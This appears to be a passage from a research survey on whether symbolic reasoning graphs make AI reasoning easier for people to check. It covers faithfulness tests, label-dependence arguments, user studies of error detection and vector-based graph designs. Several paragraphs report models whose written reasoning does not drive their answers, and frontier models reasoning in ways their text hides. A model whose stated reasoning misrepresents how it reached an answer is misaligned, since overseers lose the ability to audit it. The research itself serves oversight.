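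Reinforcement learning improved the graphs on every task, but their results against free text were mixed. The proof tasks require the complete proof to match the reference, which favors models trained on the reference's structure. On MATH, free text did far better. Senatorov and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many of these problems before and could recall solutions in words. The graphs also allow only six arithmetic operations, which may be too few for some competition problems.

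If the program's result is used as the answer, the answer follows from the graph by construction. To test whether the models relied on their graphs, Senatorov and colleagues trained further versions that wrote their own answer after the graph. They compared this answer with the program's result, then edited the graph and asked again, as Somov and colleagues had done. For example, changing april to 60 should change the total to 90. An answer passed only if it matched the program's result both before and after the edit.

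| Task | Two examples in the prompt, no training | Graph, from examples | Graph, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iGSM | 2% | 44% | 48% |
| MATH | 2% | 21% | 40% |
| ProofWriter | 29% | 49% | 52% |

Training helped on three tasks, although about half or more of the answers still failed. The Entailment task has no separate answer to test. Training also rewarded the models when their answers agreed with their graphs, so some improvement in agreement is unsurprising. The edits to the graphs are better evidence, because the reward covered only the models' own graphs.

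In GSM8K+, Senatorov and colleagues gave the arithmetic signs new meanings, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2. Executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result for 44% of the problems, but the model's written answers were right for only 0.2%. For 42%, it wrote the answer to the original problem under ordinary arithmetic. They conclude that the model wrote a sound graph and then gave a memorized answer.

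Another explanation is that the model worked through its graph with the ordinary meaning of "+". This would also give the original answer, because the original problem and the altered one have the same graph. Such a model would fail the edit test too, since the test expects the new meaning. Changing the numbers in the problem would help to distinguish this from memorization, because only a calculated answer would change.

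The results of Senatorov and colleagues don't really conflict with the Prolog trade-off. Mellgren and colleagues found that a model does best when it can reason in prose, and free text also does best on MATH. The consistent gain from reinforcement learning is over models that had learned the same graph format from examples. The studies also differ in whether they measure structure, meaning that a program has the right form, or faithfulness, meaning that the answer changes when someone edits the graph.

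### Whether the written reasoning matters

If the Prolog program is just "C = 10", an auditor might instead read the prose before it. But that prose explains the answer only if the model used it to produce the answer.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested this inside the network. They ran a model on the same question with and without a chain of thought. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states at the positions of the chain with states from the run without it, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. Their causal mediation index for that layer is

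index = max(0, D_chain − D_control) / (D_chain + D_control)

where each D is a drop in log-probability. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. They set it to 0 if both drops are tiny.

On questions that need several facts, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger phi-4, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was specially trained in reasoning, which may matter more than size. The index was almost always close to 0 on questions about common misconceptions, and tended to be higher on arithmetic problems with longer calculations.

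A model with a low index may still have used its chain of thought. It may have moved information from the chain to other positions in early layers, after which replacing the chain's states has no effect. Averaging also hides brief use, since an index of 1 in one of 36 layers and 0 in the rest averages to only 0.028. The published profiles cover just 20 questions per model, most of the models are small, and replacing hidden states can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to its use of the chain.

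The concern applies to frontier models as well as small ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that, on artificial tasks, frontier models do some reasoning that their text does not show.

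## Whether labels make a large symbolic model understandable

When a solver computes the answer from a graph, the graph really is the reasoning behind the answer. But most of what a person learns from the three triples about Acme comes from the words "supplies", "contains" and "recalled", and the solver makes no use of what those words mean. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that such words make symbolic models look much easier to understand than they are. The argument has three premises:

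1. The computation does not depend on the labels.
2. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. Without the labels, this task is the same for a node in a graph as for a neuron in a network.

Wentworth concludes that models based on logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks.

The recall example shows how the first premise works. Here are the triples with random strings in place of the names:

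```
(Acme,      supplies,    valve V7)      (kq3, tob, zu8)
(heater H2, contains,    valve V7)      (wd5, fen, zu8)
(heater H2, has status,  recalled)      (wd5, gar, mi2)

If (s, tob, p) and (h, fen, p) and (h, gar, mi2), then s is lop.
```

The solver matches kq3, zu8 and wd5 to the variables and concludes that kq3 is lop, in exactly the steps that led to "Acme is implicated". This holds for any renaming π that gives different things different names. If F stands for the facts, R for the rules and c for a conclusion, then

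F, R ⊢ c   if and only if   π(F), π(R) ⊢ π(c)

where ⊢ means "is enough to prove". The strings would also fit a story about publishing, in which Anna wrote a chapter, a book contains the chapter and the publisher has withdrawn the book. Nobody could tell from the strings which story they belong to. Wentworth makes the same point with a diagram of how the season, rain and a sprinkler affect a wet pavement, which could just as well describe the causes of a bad night's sleep.

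A few symbols are exceptions because, unlike names such as "supplies", they have a meaning built into the solver. For example, if the recall rule applied only to heaters built after 2024, replacing "2024" with a random string would break the comparison.

Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language popular in early AI research. The complaint goes back at least to McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Ireson-Paine says the paper ridicules three mistakes that McDermott admits to making too. One was giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND, GOAL or BELIEVE with no evidence that they did what the names suggested, which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", according to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*.

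The recall rule could mislead people in the same way. If a programmer changed "implicated" to "liable", the solver would output that Acme is liable, based on the same three triples. A manager might act on that word even though nobody had looked at the contract or the cause of the fault.

### What is left without the names

The second premise makes interpretability nearly the same as grounding. Several people who replied to Wentworth used the word differently. Xuan, in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, separates structural interpretability from naming interpretability. The graph of random strings keeps its structure without the names, so a reader can still see that the conclusion rests on three facts, two of which share the node zu8. The reader also knows that the computation matched a rule to facts. Researchers studying a neural network would have to discover what kind of computation it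 performed, and they would consider that a major success.

Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, adds that designers often build readable structure into the set of models that a program can learn. For example, a program that models a series of measurements may have to build its model from parts such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. The model then consists of parts that people understand, even if the program doesn't name them.

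A program can be interpretable in one of the two senses and not in the other. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin imagines a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but Khripin calls it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that it isn't interpretable, because it is wrong to read it as a tree detector.

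Khripin and Wentworth agree on what the detector does but disagree about what to call it. Even by Wentworth's standard, Khripin's property is useful in practice because it helps people see where to look for errors. Suppose a program writes "heater H2 contains valve V7" whenever the valve's number appears in the heater's parts list. Someone who knows this can predict that the program will miss valves inside bought-in assemblies, and can check some of them. If a network made the same mistake for reasons nobody could read, people might find out only after an accident.

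The third premise is doubtful where designers tie the symbols to data. Khripin points out that "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the sprinkler's valve. A factory could record "contains" when a worker scans a part's barcode and then the heater's. Nobody would have to guess what the relation stands for, even if the database called it "fen".

Wentworth replied to a similar objection by extending the argument to large programs that people write by hand. Their variables also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and this causes many ordinary bugs. For instance, a worker might scan one valve and then fit a different one. This is true, but an inspector would know to compare the scans with the heaters, whereas someone studying an unlabelled neuron first has to guess what it represents. The premise is more convincing for models that a program has learned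 from data, where no designer connected the nodes to anything.

### Five parts or a trillion

The number of parts also affects whether people can understand a model. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post agrees with its main point but considers the title too strong. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, the program is obviously easier to understand. If it takes a quadrillion with deep learning and a trillion with the program, people will understand neither. The reviewer suggests the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant inscrutable messes.

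*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not. With five inputs, a person can take in all the weights at once, but this is much harder with 50,000.

A graph can be too large for a person to read even if every node is accurately labeled. In a reply to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined a neural network turned into a graph of a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. If each description had 200 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 4,500 years to read them all. Helm-Burger considered such a graph somewhat more interpretable than the network, but guessed that it would close only 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the gap between current understanding and what critical decisions require. Those figures are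 opinion, since nobody has a way to measure the gap.

Another participant, the writer gwern, proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Xuan gave three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each is too complex for one person to understand fully, but people built all three, and specialists can find and change the part they need.

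The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that gwern had exaggerated, but thought that a model simple enough to interpret would be too simple for artificial general intelligence. He worried about programs that learn a model of the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving mathematical problems. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than one for handwritten characters, and people might no longer be able to read its structure.

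Xuan's examples are evidence that large symbolic systems can be understandable when people design them. They are weaker evidence that graphs generated by a program can be understandable. Designers divide a game engine into parts partly so that colleagues can work on it, but a program that generates a graph may not keep the parts separate unless someone designs it to do so.

### When a language model reads the labels

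Wentworth's post doesn't discuss graphs that language models write and read, so what the first premise implies for them is a matter of analysis rather than a finding. The answer depends on what draws the conclusion:

| What draws the conclusion | Effect of giving everything random names | What determines how the system uses "recalled" |
|---|---|---|
| A solver | None | The rules that contain the word |
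| A language model | The answer may change | The model's vectors |
| A solver, after a language model has matched similar labels | The matches may change | The rules, and the model's vectors for the matching |

In the first row, Wentworth's premise holds. The solver would treat "recalled" the same way if it meant "on sale", so a reader has to look at the rules to know what the word does. The labels affected the graph only before the solver started, when a language model chose them and decided which names referred to the same thing.

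The premise fails in the second row, where the answer depends on the labels. Suppose the company gives a language model the three triples without the recall rule and asks which supplier to contact. The model can answer because it has learned what recalls are and why a supplier might matter. If the company replaced the labels with the strings wd5, gar and mi2, the model could only guess. Such graphs are flexible largely because the model can use the labels this way, so nobody has to write a rule for every relation.

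But the model then uses the meaning it has learned, which exists only in its vectors and weights. A reader takes "recalled" to mean that a product is dangerous. The model might treat it as a sign that the maker has already dealt with the problem. The reader couldn't see this difference in the triple, because readable labels clarify only the input to this step, not the step itself.

Results from Senatorov and colleagues fit this analysis. When they changed the meaning of "+" in arithmetic problems, the program that ran the graphs applied the new meaning, but the model's own answers mostly did not.

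A tester could measure how much a model depends on labels by asking the same question about three versions of a graph:

- the original
- one with random strings in place of the names
- one with ordinary but unrelated words, such as the story about Anna's chapter

All three versions should include the written rule, so that a model that only follows the structure can answer each of them. The third version matters because a model may do badly on random strings just because they are unusual. If it handles Anna's chapter correctly but fails on the strings, it probably failed because the strings are unusual. If it fails on both, it was probably relying on what it knew about suppliers and recalls.

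The third row of the table is easy to overlook. Suppose one document uses "delivers" and the recall rule uses "supplies". If a language model treats the two words as synonyms, the solver's derivation will look fully explicit, although one step depends on a judgement that no rule explains. A system could record each such match as a separate premise, for example "delivers means supplies", so a person can reject it.

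### Matrices or the world

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that neural networks are hard to understand because of what they have learned. People worried about AI often call networks "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers), and many conclude that researchers should build AI from something else. According to 1a3orn, any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand, because it would have to represent nearly everything people write about.

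1a3orn also argues that general intelligence probably requires large numbers of simple connected units, as in brains, and that matrices are the easiest version of this to study. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and reading the strength of a single connection in physical hardware can take a lot of work. By contrast, a researcher can copy a network's matrices, run them again and change any number. As evidence that such study works, 1a3orn cites artificial neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

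One reply argued that this was contradictory, because if researchers can explain a network, they must be able to rewrite it in a more abstract form, so they might as well try to build that form directly. 1a3orn answered that such a form may exist without anyone being able to find it. Many networks consist of units that are either off or pass on their input. Such a network is exactly equivalent to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. But a tree that asked whether each of 100 units was on could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ endings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Methods that search for trees directly would probably never find a useful one of that size.

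*How transparency changed over time* describes a more optimistic argument. If many models come close to the best possible accuracy on a problem (a large "Rashomon set"), some of them are probably simple. The most accurate models in competitions usually aren't interpretable, but this could be because researchers don't know how to find the simple ones. The argument is plausible for predicting one outcome from a table of data, but less convincing for predicting all human text, where a model that leaves out most of the facts will lose accuracy.

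Other replies argued that form matters too. One cited chess, where programmers' handwritten rules for judging positions worked reasonably well until neural networks overtook them. Another objected that networks are also confusing for reasons that have little to do with the world. For example, they mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, though researchers now dispute how common this is. 1a3orn conceded that the essay had made interpretation sound too easy. Helm-Burger recommended keeping the matrices but dividing a system into modules, with fixed connections between them and deliberate limits on the information they exchange. 1a3orn supported this but expected there to be a limit to how modular intelligent systems could be.

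In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) applies a similar argument to programs without any matrices. If the code of a generally intelligent program directly contained facts such as "tires are usually black", it would also have to cover muddy tires and tires that aren't black, and would become too long and complex for anyone to understand. Otherwise, the program would have to learn such facts. Its learning algorithm might be short and clear, but what it learned could still be hard to understand, as happened with GPT-3, whose learning algorithm was also short and clear.

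A complete model of the world will be large whatever its form, but the form affects how easily someone can find the part they need. A company with 100,000 triples can look up everything it has recorded about valve V7, because each fact has its own line. In a neural network, the same knowledge may involve many weights that also affect other facts.

### A world-model that people could learn

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, thinks a program could write a powerful model of the world in symbols that people can learn to read. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. This would be hard, but people have experience of both. He is proposing research and has not built such a system.

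Ruthenis's main evidence is that people understand their own knowledge of the world despite being able to keep only a few things in mind at once. They do this by chunking, which means grouping details into a unit they can treat as one thing. An engineer thinks of a heater as a burner, a pump and some valves, and thinks about the inside of a valve only when it matters. Ruthenis concludes that the world itself must be understandable in steps, each simple once people have taken the earlier ones.

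Ruthenis proposes finding these units automatically through compression, which means looking for the shortest description from which a program can restore all the data. Suppose a company has 10,000 heaters of the same model, each with the same 40 parts. Listing the parts of every heater takes 400,000 triples. Stating each heater's model and listing the model's parts once takes 10,040 triples, plus a rule that heaters have the parts of their model. The shorter description includes the concept of a heater model, which people also find useful.

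A compressed description could still be in a language nobody understands. Ruthenis therefore wants to measure length in a language that people already know, such as Python. If the program prefers another language for its world-model, it has to define that language first, and the definition counts:

total length = length of the definitions + length of the world-model written with them

A neural network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would add 14 gigabytes to this total. Ruthenis expects a chain of simple definitions to be much shorter. A person could then pick any term, trace its definition back to ordinary Python and work forwards again. The program could use neural networks during its search as long as its final output is symbolic. It wouldn't have to search among symbolic models, which he agrees has failed.

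The short chain of definitions exists only if the world has the structure that Ruthenis describes. Also, no general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so a real program would have to stop at one that is merely short. That description might include a small neural network for a part of the world where the program had found nothing better.

No language makes everything written in it easy to understand. For example, a line or two of Python can express this rule: if a number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 27, the sequence climbs to 9,232 and reaches 1 only after 111 steps. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1. The definition is short and each step is trivial, but neither helps much in understanding what the rule does in general. Very short programs also tend to use tricks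 that make them harder to read, and Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind.

Some human knowledge may not be symbolic. One reply to Ruthenis gives the example "I put the large box inside of the smaller box", which people see at once is impossible, apparently without working through a proof about volumes. Ruthenis had already allowed for such cases by requiring only that the model be as understandable to people as their own knowledge is. He hopes that a program could break down the remaining intuitions by explaining its explanations. But this weakens his main evidence, because if people can't say how they recognise a face or catch a ball, their minds don't show that such skills have a readable description.

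Another reply cites Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that programs able to predict more complex data must themselves be more complex. Ruthenis answers that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they can go straight to the article they want. This is a good answer for questions that depend on a few articles. It helps less if a prediction depends on thousands of small influences across the model, because people could easily find each one but nobody could follow them all together.

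Some people doubt that anyone could build the system. A researcher who studies how programs can learn other programs told Ruthenis that the plan would require something close to a revolution in that field, where researchers already use neural networks and layered concepts. Ruthenis replied that he would approach the problem through a different line of theory. Another commenter thought that a program needs goals to decide what is worth learning, since it could otherwise study the wrinkles in shirts forever. Ruthenis suggested that people could choose the data instead.

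Readable structure may also make systems less capable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology, things will just look like a mess* argues that slight pressure towards sparsity, where only a few parts of a network are active at a time, hardly changes anything, while enough sparsity to be useful makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. At that rate, matching the result of a $1 million training run with a readable network would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Searching among symbolic programs is even less efficient.

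The loss of capability probably varies with the task. Xuan expects some loss in learning low-level visual patterns, but possibly none in learning how objects such as furniture are put together. A program might therefore learn a readable description of a heater's parts and how they connect, but still need a neural network to recognise a valve in a photograph.

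## Whether people find more errors in a graph than in text

One reason to accept the drawbacks of readable structure is that people should find it easier to check. A few recent experiments have tested this by showing people the same reasoning as text and as a graph, but they measure different things. Suppose a manager reads that heater H2 contains valve V9, so Bolt is implicated. She might identify V9 as the mistake, or she might only doubt that Bolt is the right answer. Over many cases, she also needs to know when to trust the system, because rejecting every answer would avoid all the mistakes but also discard the correct answers.

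### Short arithmetic problems

The best evidence for graphs comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, all shown in the same kind of display. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. The students had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, name the wrong step.

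| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. But the interactive displays didn't differ significantly from each other in how often students judged solutions correctly, and no two displays differed significantly in the time students took. The interactive displays also had features that plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem and a separate colour for each quantity. Interactive text, which had these features but no drawn links, achieved more than half of the graph's improvement over plain text.

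A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group, so the share of wrong steps found is a more informative measure. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study can't show much about false alarms, which would matter more in practice if most of a system's reasoning is correct. The students did not rate their confidence in their judgements. The paper also prints the same statistical test result for judging solutions, finding wrong steps and time taken, and at least some of these are probably misprints.

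The problems were easy enough for undergraduates to solve themselves, so some may have checked the answers against their own. Easy problems can also hide a difference between displays. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with a model's raw reasoning, and 16 and 17 of 18 with two visual versions. Their typical confidence was 4 or 5 with every display.

### Logic puzzles and picture puzzles

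In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and found that the benefit of a graph depends on the task. Their 204 participants worked on either verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order, or visual puzzles, in which they chose the missing picture in a pattern. GPT-5.4 wrote an argument for each answer as a graph of premises and conclusions, and the text version contained the same statements. Participants first answered a puzzle, then saw the argument and could change their answer. Five of the 15 arguments led to a wrong answer.

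The table shows how the results with the graph differed from those with text, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | No clear difference |
| Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | No clear difference | +18.6 |
| Followed right answers and rejected wrong ones, over all puzzles | No clear difference | −16.5 |

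On verbal puzzles, the graph helped only on the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often with it. The last row, which counts right and wrong answers together, shows no clear gain. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking rejected more wrong answers with the graph, but also more right ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal on visual puzzles to how people have to check each kind of argument. A reader can compare a statement about the order of seven objects directly with the puzzle's text. To check a statement about the shading of a shape, the reader has to go back to the picture, and the graph doesn't show where to look. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures.

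People preferred the display that gave them worse results. Those with verbal puzzles did better with the graph, but found it less satisfying than text and harder work. Those with visual puzzles found the graph more satisfying and more helpful, and spent 28 seconds per puzzle instead of 37, although they did worse with it.

In this study, GPT-5.4 wrote every argument to fit an answer the researchers supplied. The results therefore show how well people detect a bad argument, but can't show whether a graph helps them understand how a model reached its answer.

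### More trust without better judgement

Explanations can make people agree with a system when they have good reason not to. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. Without an explanation, they agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions. A brief account of its reasoning raised this to 81.3%, and a long one to 81.7%. Similarly, a technician who has seen a Bolt valve inside heater H2 might still accept that the valve came from Acme after reading a derivation from the files.

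*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning contained an error. People tended to find fewer errors when their trust was higher.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

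| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table doesn't fully support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgement. Full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, and their accuracy was the same as with arguments for and against. People made different mistakes in the two cases, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each figure in the last two columns is based on about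 100 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. Even the most accurate groups were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Experts who can't read the rules, and experts who can

Finding an error in a formula about a heater requires knowledge of heaters, which a logician may lack, as well as the ability to read symbols such as ∀ and ∧. An engineer may know at once that heater H2 doesn't contain valve V9 but be unable to read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) report in *STL* that training in logic helps less than one might expect. They showed 62 people rules for robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "stay out of the red zone for the first ten seconds". Participants saw them as formulas, indented English text or decision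 trees.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half the sets of rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. The form of the rules made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. They tended to approve rules that allowed the robots to lose, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

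Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret this kind of logic. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. They also describe some earlier experiments with Z, a language for specifying software:

- In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real things. This is the danger with suggestive labels.
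- In 2014, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that students on a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 79% of logical implications.

These studies all used rules rather than a language model's reasoning, and none of the newer experiments in this section repeats them with rules that a model wrote. Experts differ about which formal proofs are easy to read. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics, the logics behind many formal vocabularies, compared pairs of proofs. Some found both proofs in a pair equally demanding, while others preferred one for its structure or the type of expressions in it.

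A reader without domain knowledge can still find some errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning student who examined a model's answer to a question about baseball in 1977. He followed the links between steps and saw that the model had first written that it wasn't sure of a player's statistics, then later treated them as established. He would have needed a reference source to find the correct statistics.

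### A written proof with a formal one behind it

Another approach is to keep the plain-language version and link each step to a formal one. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested this with short mathematical proofs. A language model translates the written proof into the formal language Lean, and the system uses the Lean version to work through each step with numbers the reader chooses. For example, one theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. If the reader tries x = 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the display marks the steps that no longer hold. Readers can also click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

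Sixteen computer science students studied one set of proofs this way and another as ordinary text with a chatbot to help, then answered questions from memory. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the linked proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used preferred their descriptions of the linked proofs in 78% of comparisons for one set and 90% for the other. But the students were no better with the linked proofs at putting scrambled proof steps back in order.

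The study measured understanding, not whether the linked version helps people find mistakes. Its results also don't show how much of the benefit came from the formal proof and how much from the worked examples. Showing people how steps connect may not be enough by itself. An earlier project, e-Proofs, used videos that linked each statement to its premises. Students liked the videos, but the researchers measured no improvement in comprehension.

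The display can mislead if the two versions differ. In one test outside the study, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1, so the steps didn't match. A translation that silently corrected an error in the written proof would be more dangerous, because the reader would see a wrong step in English beside a formal version that had passed its check.

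### Beyond seven steps

None of these experiments measured accuracy and time while gradually adding nodes or new concepts to otherwise similar graphs, so the evidence on size is indirect. Siu and colleagues' rules had between 17 and 49 symbols, and people made slightly more mistakes with longer rules, but the effect was not significant. Wang and colleagues suspect that graphs help most at a moderate size, because their graphs helped only on hard verbal puzzles, where about one in six people who used them still complained about the branching. In their preliminary interviews, one participant suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or at most 20 nodes in total.

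Chen and colleagues tested a display for much longer reasoning, including a solution with 97 steps. A program marks suspicious steps, and red links show which later steps depend on them. A mathematics student started at the wrong answer and followed these links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from a digit without reducing it. The 16 participants rated the display 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. However, the researchers did not compare it with plain text or report how many errors people found. Some participants also struggled when many links crossed, and one said "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

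People will probably need a program like this to choose what to look at in a graph of thousands of nodes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it found about 80% of the wrong steps, but roughly 70% of the steps it marked contained no error. Someone who examined only the marked steps would miss the remaining errors, however readable the graph was, and would spend most of their time on false alarms.

The controlled comparisons tested whether people could find a wrong step in reasoning of at most seven steps. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study needed about ten seconds per step with the graph, so a thousand steps would take nearly three hours even if neither speed nor accuracy declined. The results apply more directly to a small part of a large graph, such as the three triples behind Acme's name, provided the program has selected every relevant fact.

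## Designs that join graphs and vectors

The graphs in those experiments had words in every node. People can read words, but a solver compares them letter by letter, so it can't connect "recalled" with "taken back by the maker". Two designs combine a graph's structure with the flexibility of vectors. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed putting vectors inside the graph instead of words. In the other design, a language model interprets the wording of a case and writes a short program for it, which a computer then runs by fixed rules.

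### Vectors in place of words

Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, argues that machines, like people, will have to build up knowledge by writing things that others can rely on, and that human language is a poor medium for this. *QNRs* (2021), the longer report behind this prospectus, attributes the problem to limited syntax and a vocabulary that isn't differentiable. Training works by making small adjustments, which words don't allow because there is nothing halfway between "valve" and "pump".

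Drexler's alternative is the quasilinguistic neural representation, or QNR. It is a graph with a vector on each node, and the nodes and links play roughly the parts that words and grammar play in a sentence. One way to write this down is

G = (N, L, x, r)

where N is a set of nodes, L is a set of directed links between them, x gives each node a vector, and r, which is optional, gives each link a vector or a type. With made-up numbers, the recall case looks like this:

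```
n1 (0.8, 0.1, …) ──(0.3, 0.9, …)──> n2 (0.2, 0.7, …)
n3 (0.1, 0.8, …) ──(0.6, 0.4, …)──> n2
n3               ──(0.9, 0.2, …)──> n4 (0.7, 0.6, …)
```

Here n1 is Acme, n2 is valve V7, n3 is heater H2 and n4 is "recalled". The links mean "supplies", "contains" and "has status". A reader needs this key because the graph contains only the numbers.

Drexler argues that this format can express strictly more than natural language. A vector can represent any word as well as things no word describes, and a directed graph can represent the syntax of any sentence as well as other patterns. For example, he says about 100 numbers can capture a face far better than a paragraph can. The vector at n3 could include what a photograph of the heater shows. The argument is sound, but it applies to the format and not to any trained system. Drexler treats the claim that QNRs would work better in practice as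 separate and harder to establish. People will also find the extra content the hardest part to read, because words can't express it.

Because a QNR uses links, a program doesn't have to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "Acme GmbH supplies it now", the program would need an earlier sentence to tell what "it" means, but in a QNR the link leads to n2.

A QNR keeps its explicit links, unlike TransE and other knowledge-graph embeddings. Drexler considers some systems already in use to be QNRs, and doesn't claim that the idea is entirely new.

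### A shared store

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler (2022) points out that researchers had found the first 824 digits of pi in a large language model. He finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion parameters is the best way to store the 824th digit. In his design, neural networks keep the skills and common sense they use all the time, while detailed knowledge goes into an external store that many systems share.

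A system could add to the store after reading a single document, without retraining. It would find items by embedding a query and looking for similar vectors. Such searches were already practical on a large scale when Drexler wrote. The online shop Taobao searched about a billion items in a space of 160 dimensions, and a DeepMind system retrieved passages of text in 10 milliseconds.

Similarity search would find the node for heater H2, and the links would then lead from the heater to the valve and on to Acme. Drexler's design needs both steps because he thinks similarity search is badly suited to representing how the parts of a statement fit together.

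Storing a long vector for every node would take a lot of space, so he suggests using a fixed vocabulary of vectors and storing only the index of each node's vector. With 65,536 vectors in the vocabulary, each index takes 2 bytes, whereas a separate vector of 160 numbers, at 2 bytes each, would take 320. However, two valves that differ slightly might get the same vector.

People or programs could also correct the store. If Acme took over from Core as the supplier of V7, someone could redirect one link, and every system that consulted the store would then retrieve Acme as the supplier. Drexler thinks this would make AI systems easier to correct, since the change wouldn't depend on what each system had experienced or what rewards it had received. But he expects some networks to absorb parts of the store through training so they don't have to look everything up. Such a network could keep naming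 Core as the supplier until its developers retrained it.

### When matching becomes a matter of degree

A solver applies the recall rule only if a heater's status is exactly "recalled". With vectors, a program can instead measure how similar the status is to the one in the rule. Suppose the rule uses the vector (1, 0) for "recalled" and a program accepts anything with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9:

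| Status in the document | Vector | Similarity to "recalled" | Exact match | Soft match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recalled | (1, 0) | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| taken back by the maker | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | No | Yes |
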